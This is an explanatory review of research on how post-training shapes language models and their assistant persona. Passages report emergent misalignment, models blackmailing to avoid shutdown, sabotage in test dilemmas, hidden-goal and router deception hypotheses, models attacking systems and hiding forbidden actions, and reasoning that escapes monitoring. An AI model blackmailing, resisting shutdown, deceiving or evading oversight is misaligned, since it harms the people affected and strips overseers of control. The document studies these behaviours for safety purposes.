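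The second copy had practiced on problems very much like the test, so its lead does not show a general improvement in reasoning. But it improved in more than format, since format errors had already leveled off.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a chat model's improvement is superficial. They trained a base model to match the chat version's probabilities, but changed only its output layer, which turns the network's internal summary of the text so far into a score for each token. The modified model can choose different words, but it processes the text exactly as before. For Llama 2, this change produced all of the improvement in refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic text, 78% of the improvement on a test of truthful answers, and 58% of the improvement in grade-school math.

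In one bakery problem, for example, the modified model set out its solution in the chat model's orderly style and correctly found that the three kinds of pastry cost $204, $160 and $330. It then gave the total as $894, where the chat model wrote $694. The totals differ by only one digit, so this error would add very little to a count of the tokens that fine-tuning changed.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The middle layers stayed similar. The last few changed most, but they were not the best ones to train. Training only the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B gave 37.5% on grade-school math, against 28% when the same method trained all layers. This suggests that the visible change in style happens mainly near the output, while gains in skill depend more on the middle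 layers.

The Olmo 3 developers found a sign that fine-tuning can change more than the format of a model's replies. They first fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions, then fine-tuned it again to give short ordinary replies. Its average score was 47.8, compared with 44.5 for a model that had only the second round, and its competition math score was 65.9, compared with 60.3. Its replies were short and contained none of the long working, so the earlier format cannot explain the gain. It also had more training overall, which may explain part of the gain.

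### What does it mean for a base model to have an ability?

The two sides mostly accept each other's measurements but disagree about what those measurements show a base model already "has". Raghavendra and colleagues have refuted the hypothesis for mathematics if having an ability means that a few examples should bring out the best possible performance. Their results are still consistent with the hypothesis if having an ability means that a small change is enough for good performance.

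Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the second meaning precise. They measure how much information someone would have to add to a model to get a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a computer program that can use those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a pretrained model makes this program short.

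No one can compute the exact minimum, so they looked for short programs and used the lengths of the best ones as upper limits. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model before testing it, and others contained a compact set of changes to the weights.

The base models initially got between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text), Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2%. The researchers used the checkpoint from before mid-training, so Olmo 3's synthetic math problems cannot explain the result. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. In the same terms, Olmo 3 32B "has" grade-school math at 72% accuracy, because such a short program is enough to bring it out, but nothing the researchers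 tried showed that it has the ability at 95%.

With the best program found, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B got 67.6%, while the same network with random weights got 1.1%. This gap helps show that the ability comes from pretraining and not from the added program.

Under this definition, the results from LIMA and Raghavendra's experiments can both be right. The first few examples can bring out considerable ability with little information, and further gains can take much more. The definition also lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Chen and colleagues, who treated anything beyond the output layer as deep. An ability can be easy to bring out by other means even when changing only the output layer fails. Changing only that layer was an inefficient way to adapt Olmo 3 7B, requiring long programs and producing low scores.

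The definition still has two problems. It needs some limit on program length, because a long enough program could contain an entire trained model and would give any ability to a network with random weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues know of no principled limit and do not set one. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. The combination to a safe may be only six digits long, but someone who doesn't know it may need hundreds of thousands of tries. Similarly, a program of a few hundred bytes could be enough to give a base model an ability, but take a great deal of data and computation to find.

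Post-training does that work once, for every later user. After pretraining, the small model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best known math score, 58.4%. After post-training, it could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had both improved the ability and made it easier to bring out. Some of this may reflect familiarity, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. Post-training also involves more than chat fine-tuning.

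### Copying ChatGPT's answers

After ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned smaller public models on its replies and reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

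ChatGPT's style carried over very well. Before fine-tuning, the Llama base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterward it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But when asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the fine-tuned model gave a completely wrong explanation, even though it wrote an overview, a list and a summary as ChatGPT had.

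Knowledge did not carry over. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the broad copies did worse than their own base models:

| Training | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The last row shows that imitation could raise the score when the examples closely matched the test. Across a wide range of subjects, the fine-tuning data was far too small to supply what ChatGPT had learned in pretraining, and adding more of it helped much less than using a larger base model. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

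The crowd workers probably missed many errors because finding them takes time and expertise. LIMA's human comparison has the same weakness, and the grades from OpenAI's models in Lin's experiment may have it too.

### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

From early 2025, distillation from stronger models, meaning training on their outputs, produced much larger gains. The main change was that the training sets contained reasoning traces, whereas earlier sets had mostly contained finished replies. A reasoning trace is a long text in which a model works through a problem, often trying several approaches and checking its results, before it answers.

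Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The exam has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 8 right answers to 15. On a larger test of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 84.0% to 92.6%.

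*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on competition problems with just 817 examples. The DeepSeek developers went much further in the other direction. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they fine-tuned six models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on 800,000 examples. The table compares four students, each with 32 billion weights, on AIME 2024:

| Student | Training examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
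|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

All four came fairly close to their teachers, and none did better. With so few problems, the smaller gaps could easily be chance, but the pattern is what we would expect if the teachers' ability set the limit.

Copying traces worked much better than copying ChatGPT's replies partly because the models that copied traces were stronger to begin with. The Llama models in Gudibande's experiments had at most 13 billion weights and had seen relatively little mathematics. *LIMO* notes that Llama 2's whole training set had 1.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. The paper argues that a few hundred examples are enough when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and the examples show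 how to apply it.

A trace also teaches something that carries over to other questions, whereas a reply that names the author of one book does not help a model name the author of another. For example, a trace that breaks a geometry problem into smaller steps gives the student a procedure, and the student may already be able to do most of the steps on its own.

The traces didn't all have to be right. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 set correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. The student must therefore have learned more from how Gemini worked than from the answers it reached. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar result in a model with 1 billion weights, where supervised examples that showed only the form were enough to teach the structure,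 and later reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

Long traces also lead the student to do more computation before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning by blocking the token that ends their model's reasoning and adding the word "Wait". In one case, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the word and counted three. Extending the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the gains eventually leveled off, and too many interruptions made the model repeat itself.

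In this case it is hard to separate format from ability. Writing out long solutions is a format that a model can learn from 1,000 examples, but using it lets the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The method helps less with missing facts, since a model cannot work out most names and dates by thinking for longer. The gains also come partly from narrow training, since most of these training sets concentrate on mathematics, science and programming, which are also the subjects of the tests. The 6,000 factual answers that helped Gudibande's models were similarly narrow.

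The choice of traces also matters. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 at random, or selected only for length or only for variety, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000. For a revised model, s1.1, they replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes as the basis for student models of several sizes. The grader judged 63.0% of the new solutions correct, and s1.1 did better than the original model.

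Ettinger and colleagues used distillation on a larger scale for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces mainly from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For some of the programming problems, they generated up to 16 solutions and kept those that passed automatic tests. On those problems, Olmo 3 therefore learned from solutions that were better than the teacher's average attempt.

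Even so, further imitation eventually stopped helping. The developers took a 7-billion-weight model that averaged 70.3 on their tests after this training. When they fine-tuned it further on replies from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2, its score fell to 64.5. They guess that the new replies were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. They then paired each of the same replies with a worse one from a tiny model and trained the 7-billion-weight model to prefer the better of the two, which raised its score to 72.9.

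## Where does an assistant's character come from?

Chat fine-tuning trains a model on an assistant's replies to thousands or millions of prompts. The finished model still behaves like a recognizable character in situations that none of those examples cover. Claude, for example, often sounds frustrated when it struggles with a task, although Anthropic never explicitly trained it to. Many researchers think traits like this come from the people and fictional characters in the pretraining text.

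### One network, many characters

To predict a text well, a base model has to keep track of both its writer and the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model can't continue the story well without representing what Linda and David believe and want. They compare a base model to an author who can write many different characters.

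Researchers call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona, because the person and the situation together predict what they will write.

According to the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pretraining to simulate a large range of personas based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit the underlying idea to several earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

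On this account, the Assistant is distinct from the network, as Hamlet is from Shakespeare. A base model can already play the Assistant while its prompt contains a few example conversations. Post-training makes the character permanent and fills in its personality, preferences and beliefs.

The choice of character also affects how capable the model seems. The web contains good and bad code, and a base model that could write good code will often write bad code because bad code is the more likely continuation. Training it to play a competent programmer brings out the ability it already had. The character can combine traits from many people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the Assistant as a patchwork of many speakers' personas, which may include values its developers never intended.

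### What insecure code implies about the coder

If the account is right, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in general.

This would explain an otherwise strange result from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond to simple programming requests with code that had security holes. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, even in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behavior that goes against what the developers intended, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. A person who slips security holes into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant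 more probable. In a more harmless case, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

A strict version of the account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. The network starts with a probability for each character $c$ that the Assistant might be, and each training example, with prompt $x$ and reply $y$, changes these probabilities:

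$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, the network gives a 99% probability to an honest Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The honest Assistant would leave a serious security hole in 1% of its programs, and the malicious Assistant would do so in 50%. The probability of a malicious Assistant rises to 34% after one insecure program and 96% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at about 1%.

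Wichers et al. and Tan et al. each tested this in 2025 with a method called inoculation prompting. When they trained a model on insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for such code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks et al. compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

The result rules out the idea that training on insecure code causes misalignment regardless of context. It is weaker evidence for personas, because a model that had only learned the rule "write insecure code when asked" would also behave normally otherwise. Emergent misalignment itself is harder to explain without something like a character that connects insecure code to world domination.

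Training a model on statements about an assistant can also change how it responds as that assistant. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Signs of other characters in the Assistant

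Chat models sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Models probably learned this from human writing, but that alone doesn't show that they simulate whole characters, since simply copying common phrases could also produce "our ancestors".

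Fictional AIs also influence an assistant's character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The result doesn't show that Claude wants to make paperclips, because the prompt had already implied a secret goal, but it does show that the model draws on such writing when it fills in an AI's motives.

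More direct evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers can break a network's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that became more active when GPT-4o was emergently misaligned. The most influential one also responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Increasing its activity made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it reduced the misbehavior. The training that misaligned the model therefore seems to have strengthened a type of character it had already learned in pretraining.

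Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that measures how much the current character resembles an assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end seems to make the model stop identifying as an AI. The same direction exists in the models' base versions, where it represents helpful, professional people. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotions equally well in the internal activity of base and chat models.

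Together, these findings make it likely that post-training builds the Assistant largely from parts that pretraining supplied. Marks and colleagues warn that the findings may overstate this reuse, because researchers may recognize features from human text more easily than features that post-training creates. Post-training does create some new features, which made up less than 1% of the total in one study. They often relate to refusing requests, handling false information or answering questions about the model's own emotions.

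### Training on text about well-behaved AIs

If the persona account is right, text about AI systems should affect how an AI assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each base model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a mid-training stage.

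One model was pretrained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. These documents were written as research papers, news stories, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and they also explained why the AI had not chosen the alternative.

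The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had created synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI assistant:

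| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The training data with less text about AI rarely showed an AI facing a serious choice, while the positive documents often described an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. The improvement was just as large in scenarios with no matching documents.

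Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. It was still well above the rate for the model trained on less text about AI, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's picture of an AI assistant somewhat worse. The added text about misbehaving AIs had a small effect, and only on scenarios that matched the text.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models on the same data, first the 2.15 million conversations in Olmo 3's Dolci Instruct dataset and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. Much of the difference between the two models therefore remained after post-training.

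After post-training, the model pretrained on extra text about misbehaving AIs unexpectedly did better than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt, though it still did worse than the one given positive text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may make it easier to recognize and suppress in later training. Chance could also have played a part, because they trained only one model of each kind. In any case, a developer can't predict an assistant's final character just by counting the good and bad AIs in its pretraining text.

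Adding the positive documents late gave most of the benefit. One model was trained on them only in an extra stage at the end of base training, with a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, it was 2 percentage points worse than a model trained on them throughout. Adding negative text late could also cause an increase in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

The positive text lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45% when it was present throughout training, with drops of 11 points on two of the tests, and to 47% when the researchers added it late. It also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The scenarios are multiple-choice questions for small models, so they measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do more than what the model would do with real tools and a real opportunity.

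### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic found this problem in its own models. In 2025, its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some, including Claude 4, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for a remedy that would also work outside this test.

They concluded that Claude's safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety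 training had mostly shaped the Claude character.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three types of dilemma:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
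| More data of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples of good behavior in the second row were very similar to the test but helped little. On the persona account, this may be because Claude already behaved well in 78% of cases, so another example of good behavior is weak evidence about its character. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong would be stronger evidence, because fewer kinds of character would give one.

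The advice data worked with far less text, even though the AI in it only advised a user who faced the dilemma. Its success depended heavily on the last step of producing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to agree with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior the company wants. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader set of alignment tests, where training on the dilemmas themselves had helped less.

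Another approach, also used by Tice and colleagues, is to change what the base model reads before chat fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character handled criticism or set boundaries. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

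In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on synthetic documents about a different specification of how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models ended up with different values. A demonstration of good behavior is usually compatible with several motives, and the earlier documents can affect which one the model adopts.

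These successes don't mean that developers can reliably choose an assistant's character. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model. The remark fits the second row of the table better than the last, and came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published more encouraging results.

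One puzzle for the persona account is that training on insecure code can change a model's behavior almost everywhere, while training on good behavior often changes it only in similar situations. Surprising behavior may carry more information about a character than expected behavior does, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference.

### Stories about people

An assistant can also pick up traits from characters who aren't AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with everyday problems. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did so in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only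 on harmless stories.

Models could even pick up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only the helper's body language suggested a dislike of working on them. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

*Story Imprinting* points out that the Assistant picking up habits from fictional characters may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about a helper called Reese who dislikes spreadsheets should teach a network something about Reese, and a good author doesn't take on the habits of every character. But the transfer was selective. When helpful characters habitually mentioned bees and dismissive ones mentioned crows, the Assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. If a system prompt made the model play someone dismissive, it picked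 up more from the dismissive characters. Networks therefore seem to store traits for types of character as well as for individuals. This still supports the broader idea that the Assistant is built from human characters, though it makes the boundary between the Assistant and other characters less clear.

The researchers used the same method to find out what sort of person the Assistant resembles. They linked some characters to universities such as Yale or Cambridge and others to less selective ones, keeping everything else the same. The Assistant adopted more of the elite group's habits and moral beliefs than the other group's. This suggests that post-training has selected a highly educated character rather than an average one, even though the model was trained on writing of every quality.

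### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that plays it might have goals of its own. A popular drawing shows the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the network only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the characters. Giving the Assistant good values would not be enough to make the model safe if something else were in control.

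One possibility in between is that the network learns a mechanism for switching between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though no character lies. A router could pursue a simple goal that none of the characters has, and studying the characters one at a time would not reveal it.

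The available experiments are evidence against both extremes. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the sentence as if it were part of a data file, with closing brackets and software settings. A base model would do much the same. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect to see some sign of them when it isn't playing the Assistant, but usually there is none.

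In another test, the researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem about dice if a coin landed heads, or the task of helping to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Since the chat model was writing the user's words, its post-training had affected more than what it writes as the Assistant.

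That result rules out a pure predictor with an Assistant fully contained inside it, but it doesn't establish a hidden agent. The Assistant's preferences may leak into other text, or the network may have learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues think such evidence does little to settle the matter. A shoggoth that always stayed in character would pass the same tests, so an answer probably requires better ways of reading a network's internal activity.

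### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

The persona account is most plausible when post-training adds little. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without human characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves. A language model trained with enough reinforcement learning could in principle develop goals the same way.

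Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect otherwise. First, much of post-training may only bring out abilities that the base model already has. Second, a network that can already simulate many people pursuing many goals can satisfy most training objectives by adjusting one of those simulations, which is probably easier than building something new. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability. The second reason applies best to tasks that a person in the pretraining text might do, and would apply less to a task like running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data.

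Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the account becoming less useful over that year. They call this an intuition, and expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. For more measurable evidence, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions that had first been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

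By December 2026, Lindsey was reporting that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model's written reasoning has also come to reveal less about why it acts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The persona account predicts that people will still be able to read a model's reasoning if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts. The account is less useful when the important steps never appear in the text, and Lindsey's team is now working more on detecting those steps in the network's internal activity.

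## Which faults does a model pick up by imitation?

A model trained to predict human text can inherit people's mistakes along with their traits. In imitation learning generally, flawed demonstrators can pass their errors on to the learner, and some newer methods try to correct for this (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Copying can also cause faults that the demonstrators never had. A model may state as fact things it never learned, make larger errors after small ones, or write as if it had information that only the original writer had.

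### Popular errors

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it a likely continuation. GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis is probably an example, because many people believe this. GPT-3 also answered 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, but that error wasn't imitative, because the model had not learned to multiply reliably. A model that predicts text better should make fewer errors like the multiplication one, but it may repeat popular myths more faithfully.

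To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. The 58% includes uninformative answers, since "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

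Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers were impossible, so the small models' advantage didn't come only from saying less. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, so the format wasn't the cause. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers had dropped some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model in particular.

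This result describes base models from 2021. Lin, Hilton and Evans suggested that training with goals other than imitating web text would help more than making models larger, and they have largely been right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Chat fine-tuning probably helps too, because a well-informed assistant is less likely to repeat a superstition than the unknown author of a web page.

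Models can pick up programmers' mistakes in the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex added more bugs of its own, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. The paper calls this misalignment because Codex was able to write better code, and did so when the prompt was good. The bugs might instead have confused the model, but the paper considers this unlikely because GitHub contains a lot of similar code.

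*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) measured a related effect in four models with up to 6 billion weights. Given the correct first part of a program, they completed it successfully 41% to 55% of the time. If that part contained a potential bug, the rate fell to between 0.5% and 3%, below the 4% to 9% they achieved with no starting code. Some of this drop comes from the task, since the models had to work around the bug and couldn't remove it. Current coding agents can run a program and edit its earlier lines, so these figures are weak evidence of how those agents perform.

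### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Unlike the mirror superstition, a hallucination can be something nobody has written before.

A base model would make up facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. Biographies teach it that a date follows "was born on". If it has never read about a particular person, its best prediction spreads the probability over the whole year, and a date sampled from that will nearly always be wrong. Putting most of the probability on "I don't know" would be a poor prediction, since biographies rarely say that.

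Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. They prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often its probabilities would misclassify statements from an even mix of valid and false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is also small because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model's probabilities don't distinguish true dates from false ones at all, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half, and nearly all the dates it writes will be wrong.

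The proof also gives a way to estimate from the training text how often a base model will get facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once, it's a sign that many others don't appear at all.

A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", or by reciting its training text, but it would then be a bad predictor. The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is anything the source documents might contain, so a superstition copied from the web would not count as a hallucination.

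Chat fine-tuning can make hallucination worse. Gudibande and colleagues had warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know might teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They first asked the model thousands of factual questions, many times each, with different example prompts. They labeled a fact "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "unknown" if the model never got it right, even with random sampling. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from a single category and tested them on new questions:

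| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

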